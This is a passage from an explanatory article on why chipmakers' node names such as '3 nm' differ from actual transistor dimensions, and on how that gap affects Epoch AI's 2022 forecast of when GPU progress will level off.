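# Using reported process sizes as a stand-in for transistor dimensions in hardware forecasts

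## Transistor dimensions, process sizes and trend forecasts

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing technology, called a node, with a process size in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The process size falls with each generation, for example from 7 nm to 5 nm to 3 nm. Nodes are usually named after their process size, so TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, sells its "3 nm" technology as N3. Chip databases list a process size for each product, and some forecasters of computing hardware have used those listings as a record of how much transistors, the switches that chips compute with, have shrunk.

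On a "3 nm" chip, however, the gate, which turns the transistor on and off, is roughly 16 nm long. *Negative Capacitance Enables FinFET Scaling Beyond 3nm Node* (2020) reports that length as the target for the node in the 2018 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast. TSMC did not specify the gate length of its own process, but a rough estimate on the forum of SemiWiki, a trade site, is also about 16 nm. *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 forecast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, extended the falling process size to about 0.7 nm, roughly the scale of an atom, to estimate when transistors would stop shrinking. A 16 nm gate is much further from that limit than the 3 nm label suggests.

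Forecasters of AI care about that date because faster chips have supplied much of the computing power behind AI. Developers train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The amount of calculation in a training run is the product of its length, the number of processors, the peak speed of each in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and the share of that speed the run uses. Constantin used this formula in *The Transistor Cliff* (2023) and saw little room for longer training runs. Peak speed had been doubling roughly every two years, mostly because of smaller transistors and more cores (the units of a chip that calculate side by side). In one of her scenarios, stacked chips keep the trend going and peak speed rises about a hundred-thousandfold by 2040. In a more pessimistic one, it rises a hundredfold by 2030 and then stops, so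 developers who want more computing power have to buy many more chips.

The cost of computing also affects AI forecasts. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates when someone will train transformative AI, has computation per dollar as one of its four adjustable inputs. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* argues that the usual limits on shrinking transistors often greatly understate how much scaling is still available, and that there are plausible ways to keep making computing cheaper even without smaller transistors.

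### How a transistor switches

Nearly all chips compute with field-effect transistors. Current enters the transistor at the source, flows through the channel, and leaves at the drain. The channel is a piece of semiconductor, almost always silicon. The gate is an electrode separated from the channel by a thin insulator. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that draws mobile charge into the channel, allowing current to flow. Without the voltage, the channel holds too little mobile charge to conduct, and the transistor is off.

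Gate length is the length of the gate electrode along the path of the current. A shorter gate suggested a faster switch, which is why Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* describes gate length as historically the most important dimension for performance. But a transistor also has to block current when it is off. When the source and drain are very close together, the gate has less control over the channel between them, and current leaks through. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that leakage is one of the things that have shaped transistor design over the years.

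Engineers have responded by putting the gate around more of the channel. In the older planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the chip's surface and the gate covers only its top. In a FinFET, the channel is a tall, narrow fin of silicon with the gate on three sides. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) attributes the FinFET's better control over the current to this shape. The fin's thickness is called the fin width, and a thin fin helps because no part of it is far from the gate.

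A nanosheet transistor (also called "gate-all-around") has a stack of horizontal silicon sheets in place of the fin, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. *Wafer-Level 1/f Noise Characterization of Scaled P-Type Nanosheets* (2026) describes one from imec, a Belgian research centre, with a channel 17 nm wide and 6.5 nm thick and a gate 19 nm long. According to SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling*, a more tightly confined channel with more gates around it generally allows a shorter gate.

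The complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) is a design for future nodes that saves space by stacking transistors, which doesn't require a shorter gate. Logic circuits combine n-type transistors, which switch on when the gate voltage is high, with p-type transistors, which switch on when it is low. Earlier designs place the two types side by side, while a CFET puts one on top of the other. This cuts the area of a basic logic cell by about 40 per cent, according to *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (Knobloch, Smets and colleagues, 2025).

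### The dimensions of one layout

Manufacturers keep the details of their advanced processes confidential, so academics build imitations from public information. One is the predictive "3 nm" FinFET technology that Choi, Jung and colleagues designed in *PROBE3.0* (2023). Seen from above, its fins are thin strips running from left to right, and its gates are wider strips that cross the fins at right angles. Current flows along a fin and through the stretch that the gate covers. Gate length is therefore measured from left to right, and fin width is measured up and down the page. Metal wires run in layers above the transistors and connect them.

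| Dimension | What it measures | Value in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Fin width | Thickness of the upright silicon fin that carries the current | 6 nm |
| Gate length | Length of the gate electrode along the path of the current from source to drain | 16 nm |
| Metal pitch | Smallest centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring wires | 24 nm |
| Gate pitch | Smallest centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring gates with room for a contact | 45 nm |
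| Cell height | Height of the standard blocks from which designers assemble logic circuits | 144 nm |

Gate pitch is also called contacted gate pitch or contacted poly pitch (CPP), and half the metal pitch, 12 nm here, is called the half-pitch. Choi and colleagues list the 16 nm dimension as "gate width" because it is the width of the gate strip on the drawing. They also offer shorter cells of 100 and 120 nm.

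All five are larger than 3 nm, and the smallest is 6 nm. The real process has similar dimensions where the two can be compared. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives a gate pitch of 48 nm, a minimum metal pitch of 23 nm and a cell height of 143 nm for N3E, the version of N3 meant for most of TSMC's customers.

Gate length and fin width measure the transistor itself, while the pitches and the cell height measure how much room it takes up, and these two sets of dimensions can change separately. The gate pitch has to fit one gate length, the width of one metal contact and two spacers, the insulating strips that keep gate and contact apart. In the layout, the gate takes up 16 nm of the 45 nm pitch, and the contact and spacers take up the other 29 nm. Shrinking the gate alone therefore cannot bring the pitch below 29 nm. Cell height is the metal pitch multiplied by the number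 of wiring tracks that fit in the cell. Six tracks at a 24 nm pitch make a cell 144 nm high, and a designer who manages with five can reduce that to 120 nm without making any wire thinner.

Gate pitch and cell height together determine transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* multiplies gate pitch, the horizontal measure, by cell height, the vertical one, to get the area of a unit cell. In the layout, that area is 45 × 144 = 6,480 square nanometres. Reducing both dimensions by 30 per cent gives 31.5 × 100.8, or about 3,175 square nanometres. This is 49 per cent of the original area, so slightly more than twice as many cells fit on the same piece of silicon. WikiChip's *Technology Node* gives the same condition for a new node to double density, but uses metal pitch instead of cell height.

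Reducing both cell height and gate pitch by 30 per cent roughly halves a cell's area, which doubles transistor density. Halving the cell height while leaving the gate pitch unchanged also halves the area, so a doubling of density is not evidence that gates have become shorter.

### From a trend to a date

Something that shrinks by 30 per cent per generation loses fewer nanometres each time, and its graph is a curve that flattens out. Forecasters prefer to plot the logarithm of the size, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a straight line. This is a log-linear trend:

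log10(size) = a − b × year

Here *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is the yearly fall in log10 size. In Epoch AI's fit to process size, *b* is 0.0633, so each year's size is about 0.864 (10^−0.0633) times the previous year's, a fall of 13.6 per cent.

The halving time is the number of years in which the size falls by half. Halving a number lowers its log10 by log10(2), about 0.301, whatever the number was to begin with. So:

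halving time = log10(2) / b

With *b* at 0.0633, the halving time is 4.76 years. A 30 per cent reduction takes roughly two and a half years. If both sides of a rectangle halve every 4.76 years, its area halves in half that time, 2.38 years.

To get a date, the forecaster picks a threshold and finds where the line crosses it. The natural choice of threshold is a floor, meaning the smallest value that engineers expect a given physical dimension to reach in usable chips. The wait is the distance on the logarithmic scale divided by the yearly fall:

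years left = (log10(size today) − log10(threshold)) / b

From 3 nm to 0.7 nm the distance is 0.632, and 0.632 divided by 0.0633 is almost exactly ten years.

The forecast date depends on the ratio between the starting size and the threshold, and just as much on the rate of shrinkage. Doubling the threshold or halving the starting size brings the date forward by one halving time. The calculation assumes that the dimension keeps shrinking at the same rate until it reaches the threshold. If the dimension shrinks more slowly as it nears its lower limit, it will reach the threshold later than forecast, if at all.

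### Three jobs for a proxy

Epoch AI used process size as a proxy for transistor size because its GPU dataset listed process sizes but not transistor sizes. Measured dimensions are harder to find. When TSMC presented its 3 nm technology in two papers, SemiWiki complained that one gave only the gate pitch and the other only the minimum metal pitch.

Process size can serve at least three purposes in a forecast, and how good a proxy it needs to be varies greatly among them.

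Process size can be used to rank chips from older, coarser technology to newer, finer technology, as long as it falls whenever the physical dimension falls. The ranking is still correct if process size differs from the physical dimension by a large factor, even one that changes from node to node. It fails only when the two measures order the nodes differently, for example if a manufacturer lengthened the gate at a new node but still gave the node a smaller number.

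Forecasters can use reported process sizes to estimate how quickly transistor dimensions halve, even if those sizes are wrong, provided they are wrong by the same factor every year. A constant factor shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope, which determines the halving time. If the factor drifts, the estimated halving time is wrong too. For example, if the reported process size halved every five years while gate length halved every ten, process sizes would still rank every generation correctly but would overstate the rate of shrinking by a factor of two.

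The most demanding use of process sizes is comparing them with a physical limit, because the limit is a length in nanometres for one particular dimension. The process size must either equal that dimension or be converted to it by a known factor. Moore explains that 1 nm is scarcely the width of five silicon atoms, so anyone who takes node names for lengths will think progress is about to end, although most of the critical features of a "7 nm" transistor are considerably larger than 7 nm.

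Process size can give the correct rate of shrinkage for a transistor dimension but the wrong distance to its limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dimension is always exactly four times the process size and that both halve every five years. The process size then ranks every node correctly and gives the right halving time. Now suppose that the dimension cannot shrink below 3 nm. At the "3 nm" node, a forecaster who compares the process size with this floor would wrongly conclude that shrinking is over. The dimension is still 12 nm and would take two more halvings, or ten years, to reach the floor.

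## What a reported process size refers to

For the first few decades of chipmaking, a process size measured two parts of the chip at once. IRDS's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020) explains that in the 1970s, the 1980s and most of the 1990s the gate length and the half-pitch of the tightest metal wires were essentially the same, so manufacturers named the node after that one value. Customers could use it to judge density, because closely spaced wires leave room for more circuits, and speed, because shorter gates made faster transistors. According to WikiChip, for example, the gates in Intel's 0.5 µm process were 500 nm (0.5 µm) long. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Node By Any Other Name* reports that the half-pitch still matched the name in the early 1990s, at both 0.5 µm and 0.35 µm.

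A new generation typically reduced both dimensions to about 70 per cent of their previous values. Anyone who extrapolated process sizes at that time was also extrapolating gate length.

### Why gate length broke away

Gate length and half-pitch diverged because different chipmakers had different priorities. Makers of DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's main memory, focused on shrinking the half-pitch to fit more bits on a chip, while microprocessor makers shortened the gate to get faster clocks.

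IRDS links the split to the spread of the PC among consumers in the late 1990s, when buyers expected faster machines more often. Manufacturers began introducing a new microprocessor technology every two years instead of every three or four, and cutting gate length to 60 per cent of its previous length each generation instead of 70. After three generations, a gate that shrinks to 60 per cent each time has 22 per cent of its original length, while a half-pitch that shrinks to 70 per cent still has 34 per cent.

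WikiChip lists 200 nm gates for Intel's 250 nm process of 1997 and 130 nm gates for its 180 nm process. Moore reports that gates were 70 nm long at the 130 nm node. Intel's 65 nm process of 2005 had 32 nm gates and a half-pitch of 105 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The process size no longer matched either dimension, since the gate length was about half that size and the half-pitch was about 1.6 times that size.

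Then gates nearly stopped shrinking. Before the 130 nm node, engineers could use Dennard scaling, which reduces a transistor's length, width and gate insulator thickness by the same factor. According to IRDS, this gave faster switching at the same power per unit of area. *A Brief History of Process Node Evolution* (Shukla, 2018) explains that Dennard scaling also requires a lower voltage at each generation, because otherwise the electric field inside the smaller transistor would rise. But a lower voltage leaves less difference between "on" and "off", so transistors that should be off leak more current, and shortening the channel makes the leak worse.

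Power limits also removed much of the reason for shortening the gate. Manufacturers could not run a processor above 5 or 6 GHz and keep it within about 120 to 130 watts, so faster transistors no longer gave them a faster clock. IRDS notes that designers turned from maximising speed to saving power.

Engineers could also improve a transistor by straining its silicon, which means stretching or squeezing the crystal so that charge moves through it more easily. As Moore explains, this made transistors faster and more efficient without making the gate much shorter. New insulators helped too, because they let the gate act strongly on the channel through a thicker layer that leaks less.

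It is not entirely clear when the stall began. WikiChip dates it to Intel's 45 nm process, for which it lists a 25 nm gate, and adds that gates became longer after the 32 nm node. Shukla writes that the effective channel length stayed constant from 90 nm to 32 nm. Effective channel length is somewhat shorter than gate length, because the source and drain extend slightly under the gate, but the two usually change together. The 25 nm figure is therefore hard to reconcile with Shukla's account and is best treated as uncertain.

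In 2011 Intel switched to FinFETs at its 22 nm node. The gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide, so none of the dimensions on Moore's list was 22 nm. The gate length had been half the process size at the 65 nm node, but now exceeded it. Paolo Gargini, the chairman of IRDS, told Moore that the number "had by then absolutely no meaning".

Changing the transistor's shape allowed somewhat shorter gates. SemiWiki puts the practical minimum gate length at around 30 nm for a planar transistor, 16 nm for a FinFET and 13 nm for a nanosheet. The minimum fell by a little more than half over these two design changes, while Intel's process size went from 32 nm to 1.8 nm.

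Chips could still become denser, because the gate takes up only part of the space that a transistor needs. Shukla reports that gate pitch and metal pitch at the 32 nm node were around 110 to 130 nm across different foundries (companies that make chips for others). A 30 nm gate would fill only about a quarter of a 120 nm pitch, which left plenty of other space to shrink.

### The 70 per cent rule

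Because the half-pitch and the gate length had diverged, manufacturers had some freedom in naming their nodes. According to IRDS, a few companies first averaged the two, which gave a smaller and more impressive number than the half-pitch alone. Some later used only the gate length. Eventually, the number in a new node's name was set at 70 per cent of the previous one.

It can be difficult to tell which method produced a name. For Intel's 65 nm process, the average of the gate length and half-pitch is 68.5 nm, and 70 per cent of the previous name, 90 nm, is 63 nm. Both are fairly close to 65 nm.

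The rule produces the sequence 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32, 22 and 16 nm, which continues with some rounding through 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm. Some numbers in chip databases fall between these steps because foundries also sold "half nodes", for which they shrank an existing design to about 90 per cent. For example, 28 nm is the half node of 32 nm.

Each new name implied a doubling of density, because shrinking both sides of a cell to 70 per cent doubles density. On this reading, a process size could still be informative even if no part of a "5 nm" chip measured 5 nm, as long as manufacturers moved to the next name only when density had doubled.

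In TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Intel complained that some companies had advanced their node names with little or no increase in density. The same complaint could be made about recent nodes. Samsung's first "2 nm" process improved area by 5 per cent over its second "3 nm" process, according to a company statement in PC Gamer's *Samsung's next-gen 2nm node is in mass production*. If the name had followed the area, the new process would have been called "2.9 nm".

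TSMC's step from 3 nm to 2 nm raised density by a factor of about 1.15. If transistor dimensions had shrunk in proportion to the names, the factor would have been 2.25. A factor of 1.15 would justify a name of about "2.8 nm". However, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* notes that TSMC's figure is for a chip that is half logic, 30 per cent SRAM (fast on-chip memory) and 20 per cent analogue circuits. SRAM has barely shrunk in recent generations, so the logic alone probably improved by more than 15 per cent, though it would have to improve far more to reach 2.25.

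The industry's roadmaps tried to keep defining generations by a measured dimension. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), from the predecessor of IRDS, introduced a separate label, "hp" followed by a number, because press announcements about logic nodes were confusing people. The number was the smallest half-pitch of the wires on any chip in the industry, which at the time was in DRAM. IRDS still uses the half-pitch to date generations. It places the technology that manufacturers sold as "5 nm" in 2020 in the 18 nm generation, because the tightest wires had a pitch of 36 nm. IRDS has also proposed naming nodes by their gate pitch and metal pitch.

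### Measured dimensions by node

Manufacturers have published less about each node as node names have drifted from physical dimensions. Intel's conference paper *Intel 4 CMOS Technology Featuring Advanced FinFET Transistors* gives the gate pitch, fin pitch and minimum metal pitch in its abstract. TSMC presented its 2 nm technology, N2, at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) in December 2024, but Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, complained that the paper contained no pitches.

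Measurements of Samsung's 2 nm process, SF2, exist but are not public. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026) describes a teardown of the first phone processor made with SF2, but the public summary gives no dimensions, and the firm sells its detailed analyses to subscribers. Intel has disclosed more about 18A, its 2 nm-class process. In June 2026 it gave a gate pitch of 50 nm and cell heights of 160 and 180 nm, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists a pitch of 32 nm for the lowest metal layer.

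In the table, a dash marks a missing value and "n/a" a transistor without fins. All dimensions are in nanometres.

| Node | Process size | Gate length | Fin width | Gate pitch | Metal pitch | Gate length ÷ process size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 0.25 µm (1997) | 250 | 200 | n/a | — | — | 0.80 | WikiChip |
| Intel 0.18 µm | 180 | 130 | n/a | — | — | 0.72 | WikiChip |
| 130 nm | 130 | 70 | n/a | — | — | 0.54 | Moore |
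| Intel 65 nm (2005) | 65 | 32 | n/a | — | 210 | 0.49 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Intel 45 nm | 45 | 25 (uncertain) | n/a | — | — | 0.56 | WikiChip |
| 32 nm, several foundries | 32 | — | n/a | 110–130 | 110–130 | — | Shukla |
| Intel 22 nm (2011) | 22 | 26 | 8 | — | 80 | 1.18 | Moore |
| Intel 7 | 7 (originally 10) | — | — | 54 or 60 | 40 | — | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC N7 | 7 | — | — | 57 | — | — | Angstronomics |
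| TSMC N5 | 5 | — | — | about 51 | — | — | WikiChip Fuse |
| Intel 4 | 4 | — | — | 50 | 30 | — | *Intel 4 CMOS Technology Featuring Advanced FinFET Transistors* |
| Intel 3 | 3 | — | — | 50 | 30 | — | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC N3B | 3 | — | — | 45 | — | — | WikiChip Fuse |
| TSMC N3E | 3 | about 16 (FinFET minimum) | — | 48 | 23 | 5.3 or more | WikiChip Fuse, SemiWiki |
| TSMC N2 (2025) | 2 | — | n/a | — | — | — | Jones |
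| Samsung SF2 | 2 | — | n/a | — | — | — | TechInsights |
| Intel 18A | 1.8 | — | n/a | 50 | 32 | — | Intel, Tom's Hardware |

The gate pitch for N5 is calculated from the 0.94 scaling factor that WikiChip Fuse gives for N3E. For N3E's gate length, the table uses SemiWiki's approximate minimum for any FinFET, so the real gate may be longer.

The ratio of gate length to process size fell from 0.80 to about 0.5, rose above 1 at Intel's 22 nm node, and had reached about 5 or more by N3E. Most of this change came between Intel's 65 nm node and N3E, when process size fell by a factor of about 22 and gate length by a factor of no more than about two. Gate lengths for the three processes in the 2 nm class are not public. If SemiWiki's minimum gate length of 13 nm for nanosheets is right, the ratio is at least 6.5 for N2 and SF2, and at least 7.2 for 18A.

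The pitches track the process size a little better than gate length does, but they have levelled off too. Between Intel 3 and Intel 18A, the process size falls by 40 per cent, while the gate pitch stays at 50 nm and the metal pitch rises from 30 to 32 nm. The chip still becomes denser because the height of Intel's high-density cells drops from 210 to 160 nm, which makes a unit cell 24 per cent smaller. 18A also delivers power from the back of the chip, which frees some wiring space above the transistors.

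The 2020 IRDS roadmap projected smaller dimensions for this generation. It listed a gate pitch of 42 nm and a metal pitch of 20 nm for the node that the industry would label "2.1", with production in 2025.

TSMC sells two quite different processes, N3B and N3E, as 3 nm. WikiChip Fuse treats them as separate lineages with different design rules. N3E came later and has a gate pitch of 48 nm, compared with 45 nm for N3B. In *IEDM 2022*, Jones (2023) thought that TSMC had relaxed several pitches to improve performance and yield (the share of chips that work). In a database, both processes have a process size of 3 nm.

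### From a node name to a database entry

The process size listed in a GPU database comes from the name the manufacturer chose for the process, not from measuring a transistor. TechPowerUp, a hardware site, lists a single process size on each GPU's page, alongside details such as the manufacturer and the number of transistors. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) uses data from TechPowerUp, WikiChip and the vendors' own websites on 4,031 processors, including 1,929 GPUs, that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since 2000. Its process sizes are therefore also based on manufacturers' names.

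Epoch AI maintains a more recent dataset of machine-learning hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it covers more than 180 accelerators, such as GPUs and tensor processing units (TPUs), and was last updated on 19 November 2026. Neither this description nor the paper by Sun and colleagues gives a rule for converting a node name into nanometres.

A rule for what process size to enter was hardly necessary when nodes had names like "28 nm", but it matters more for names like Intel 7, 18A and 4N, where someone has to choose the number. Forecasters can convert the error from a bad choice into years using Epoch AI's trend, in which process size falls by 13.6 per cent a year.

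In the simplest case, a company renames a process without changing the technology. Intel renamed its 10nm Enhanced SuperFin process Intel 7, and its planned 7 nm process Intel 4, as EEJournal (2022) reports. On Epoch AI's trend, the step from 10 to 7 equals 2.4 years of progress, and the step from 7 to 4 equals 3.8 years. A database that records the new names will show Intel catching up by that much at once. If it uses the old name for old chips and the new name for new ones, the same process will appear at two different sizes.

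Custom names leave more room for interpretation. "4N" is Nvidia's name for a process that TSMC adapted for it. The process belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family, so an editor could reasonably enter 4, from the name, or 5, from the family. The difference corresponds to 1.5 years of the trend in process size. Nvidia calls the process for its later Blackwell GPU "4NP", while Lammers's report on the 2024 IEDM lists it as TSMC's "N4P (4 nm)". Using either the name or the family is defensible, but a dataset that switches between them will contain jumps caused by its editors' choices.

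A harder problem is that chips with the same reported process size can differ greatly in density. According to WikiChip, Intel's old 10 nm process was comparable to the foundries' 7 nm processes. TSMC's and Samsung's processes have differed as much under identical names. Jones calculated that TSMC's densest logic cells were 1.30 times as dense as Samsung's at 5 nm. TSMC then increased density by a factor of up to 1.56 at 3 nm, and Samsung by 1.35 with the second version of its 3 nm process. By these figures, TSMC's densest 3 nm cells are about 1.5 times as dense as Samsung's.

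Chips with different reported process sizes can also perform the same. Samsung made Apple's A9 phone processor at "14 nm" and TSMC made it at "16 nm". Jones notes that the two versions performed identically, although their process sizes are nearly a year apart on the trend.

Sun and colleagues used only GPUs made by TSMC to analyze transistor density and power, because foundries tend to measure process size differently. Among these GPUs, those with the same process size had similar densities, whether AMD or Nvidia had designed them. So for one foundry, at least up to 2019, a reported process size identified a fairly uniform technology. N3B and N3E suggest that this is becoming less true even within TSMC.

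Some products do not have a single process size. Sun and colleagues counted only one chip on cards that carry several GPU chips, and they treated a package as a single chip if its chips were joined closely enough for software to use them as one. Neither rule determines a process size when the chips are made on different nodes. Intel's Ponte Vecchio GPU combines compute chips from TSMC's N5, base chips from Intel 7 and communication chips from TSMC's N7. Its process size could be 5 nm, 7 nm, or 10 nm under the old name for Intel 7. The largest of these is twice the smallest, a difference equal to 4.8 years of the trend.

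When a package combines parts made on different nodes, the compute chips' process size is the natural one to use in a forecast of computing performance, since those chips do the calculations. But the package's total transistor count and area include the other parts, so a density calculated from those totals is an average across nodes.

The date in a GPU database can also mislead, because it is the product's release date, which may be long after the node went into production. TSMC marked the start of volume production at 3 nm in December 2022, and two years later Nvidia's Blackwell was still on a 4 nm process. TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, went into volume production in the second half of 2025, and TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* notes that the first 2 nm products are not AI data-centre chips. The ones it examines are Samsung's Exynos 2600 for phones and Intel's Panther Lake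 for PCs.

If GPUs always came two years after a node's first use, their trend line would shift two years later but keep the same slope. A growing lag flattens the slope. Suppose that process size at first use halves every five years, and that over ten years of new nodes the lag for GPUs grows from one year to two. GPUs then take eleven years to cover the same range of sizes, so their halving time is 5.5 years even though the foundries have not slowed down.

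### Plateaus and product mix

A log-linear trend falls steadily, but process sizes fall in steps. One of the longest plateaus for GPUs was at 28 nm. AMD and Nvidia released 28 nm GPUs from about the start of 2012 until 2016, when their new designs moved to 14 and 16 nm.

The effect on a fitted slope depends on where the data begin and end. Take a simplified history of leading GPUs with one data point a year, at 28 nm from 2012 to 2015, 16 nm from 2016 to 2018 and 7 nm from 2019 to 2021:

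| Years in the fit | Points at 28 nm | Fitted halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2021 | 4 of 10 | 3.7 years |
| 2012–2018 | 4 of 7 | 5.8 years |
| 2015–2021 | 1 of 7 | 2.9 years |

The two seven-year fits differ by a factor of two, although they come from the same history and share four data points. Using data from several decades would reduce the problem, since any one plateau would be a small part of the range. A long plateau near either end would still affect the slope considerably, because points far from the middle of the range have the most influence in a linear regression.

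Technology can also keep improving while process size stays the same. James counts six years and four versions of Intel's 14 nm process before 10 nm arrived. In that time, Intel made the fins taller, thinner and closer together to get more current from each unit of area. These changes don't affect a chip's process size, so the trend shows several years of gradual work as one sudden step when the number drops.

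Sun and colleagues found that vendors tend to use a new node for high-end products first, while low-end products may stay on an older one. A regression that includes every product therefore estimates the average process size on sale, which is larger than the smallest one available. As long as the mix of high-end and low-end products is stable, this raises the regression line without changing its slope.

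A changing mix of chips also alters the slope. Suppose leading chips follow Epoch AI's trend, with its halving time of 4.76 years, and cheap chips use nodes five years older. If a dataset contains only leading chips in its first year, and the share of cheap ones grows steadily to half after ten years, the fitted halving time is 6.3 years. Conversely, a dataset that starts with all kinds of graphics cards and ends with mostly AI accelerators will show process size falling faster than it did at either end of the market.

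New nodes also have little effect on a trend fitted to this kind of dataset, because few products use them yet. When Sun and colleagues wrote their paper, only eight 7 nm GPUs had been released, compared with more than 1,900 GPUs in the dataset. A forecaster who wants to know how fast the leading edge is moving can avoid much of this by keeping only the first GPU at each node from a single foundry. That leaves perhaps a dozen data points over two decades, so the slope has a wider margin of error, and the process sizes are still names rather than measured transistor dimensions.

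## A GPU forecast built on process size

In Epoch AI's 2022 forecast, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how fast a single GPU can become before transistors stop shrinking. They measured speed as peak FLOP/s in FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits. They left out tensor cores, which newer GPUs use to multiply matrices, usually at lower precision. One part of their model estimates a GPU's speed from its features, and the other extends the trend in each feature until it reaches a limit.

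### Choosing two features

The forecast uses 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the data are based on Sun and colleagues' collection, so the process sizes are the names manufacturers give their processes. That collection dates from 2019, so someone must have added the 2020 and 2021 chips later.

The starting year probably comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an earlier study of 470 GPUs. Older graphics chips were poorly suited to general computing, and most of their data sheets did not list FLOP/s. Epoch AI released the code for that study's charts but could not release the data.

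The 2022 dataset has about 150 features, of which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu judged 21 to be plausibly relevant. They kept those whose correlation with FLOP/s was above 0.5 or below −0.5, then narrowed these to the nine that followed a steady trend over time. They dropped three of the nine for lacking a causal role of their own, including transistor count, which they regarded as a consequence of transistor size. The remaining six were the number of cores, process size, clock speed, memory size, memory clock speed and memory bandwidth.

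They then compared how well different combinations of features predicted FLOP/s. In the table, r² is the share of variation a fit explains. BIC, the Bayesian Information Criterion, rewards a close fit and penalises each extra feature, so lower is better.

| Features in the fit | r² | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Process size | 0.508 | 2708 |
| Cores | 0.936 | −1281 |
| Cores, process size | 0.950 | −1753 |
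| Cores, clock speed | 0.947 | −1218 |
| Cores, clock speed, process size | 0.947 | −1211 |
| All six | 0.968 | −1665 |

Epoch AI chose cores and process size, partly because this pair has the lowest BIC. But BIC values are comparable only between fits to the same data. Many of the GPUs have no listed clock speed, so the fits that include clock speed use far fewer GPUs, and their higher BIC doesn't show that they are worse.

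Among the chips with a listed clock speed, adding process size to a fit that already has cores and clock speed leaves r² at 0.947 and makes the BIC slightly worse. This makes sense because manufacturers calculate peak speed from cores and clock speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that each core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so peak FLOP/s is twice the number of cores times the clock speed. Once the number of cores is known, process size helps mainly as a stand-in for clock speed, which rose as process size fell.

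### The performance equation

The fitted equation is:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.0674 + 0.9186 × log10(cores) − 0.3970 × log10(process size)

Doubling the number of cores multiplies FLOP/s by 2^0.9186, or 1.89. Halving the process size with the same number of cores multiplies it by 2^0.3970, or 1.32.

The second effect is about as large as one would expect if process size were standing in for clock speed. In the equation, going from 90 nm to 7 nm multiplies FLOP/s by 2.8, and Sun and colleagues found that GPU clock speeds had tripled, from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. They called rising clock speed the most important cause of faster GPUs, but the number of cores grew much more, about 47-fold between 2006 and 2021 on Epoch AI's trend.

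Nvidia's L40 is a useful test because it was released in 2022, after the dataset ends. It has about 18,100 cores. With a process size of 5 nm, the equation gives 5.0 × 10^13 FLOP/s, but Epoch AI lists about 9 × 10^13. The L40 is faster than predicted because of its clock speed. The prediction corresponds to a clock of about 1.4 GHz, while the listed performance corresponds to about 2.5 GHz.

### The two trends and their dates

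Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a log-linear trend to each feature:

log10(cores) = −221.6495 + 0.1113 × year

log10(process size) = 128.8780 − 0.0633 × year

The number of cores per GPU doubles every 2.70 years, and process size halves every 4.76 years. The trend fits process size (r² = 0.879) much better than cores (r² = 0.411), because cheap and expensive GPUs from the same year can differ widely in core count.

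Putting both trends into the performance equation gives the growth in speed. Cores add 0.9186 × 0.1113 = 0.102 a year to log10 FLOP/s, and process size adds 0.3970 × 0.0633 = 0.025. At the total of 0.127 a year, speed doubles every 2.36 years, close to the 2.34 years that Epoch AI reports for the median GPU.

So falling process size directly accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. If process size stopped falling but the number of cores kept growing at the same rate, the doubling time would rise from 2.36 to 2.94 years, so growth would slow but not plateau. The forecast plateau comes from the additional assumption that a chip whose transistors no longer shrink will eventually run out of transistors for new cores.

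The year in which process size reaches a threshold comes from rearranging its trend:

year = (128.8780 − log10(threshold)) / 0.0633

| Threshold | Slope 0.0633 | Slope 0.06335 | Slope 0.06325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 2028.5 | 2026.8 | 2030.1 |
| 1.5 nm | 2033.2 | 2031.6 | 2034.8 |
| 0.7 nm | 2038.4 | 2036.8 | 2040.0 |

The last two columns show how sensitive these dates are to rounding. Any slope between 0.06325 and 0.06335 appears as 0.0633 in print. Because the equation counts from year 0, it multiplies the rounding error by more than 2,000, which alone can move a recalculated date by about a year and a half in either direction. Rounding hardly changes the gaps between the thresholds, which are 4.8 years from 3 to 1.5 nm and 5.2 years from 1.5 to 0.7 nm.

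### A range of size limits

Epoch AI describes its forecast as assuming that transistors stop shrinking at around 0.7 nm, the fin width of a laboratory prototype. But the simulation uses 0.7 nm as a lower bound, and most of the limits it samples are well above that.

Each limit is 0.5 nm plus a random number from a log-normal distribution, meaning that the natural logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. The curve has its centre (mu) at 0 and a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.5. The median of the random number is e^0 = 1, so the median limit is 1.5 nm. Ninety per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, which gives:

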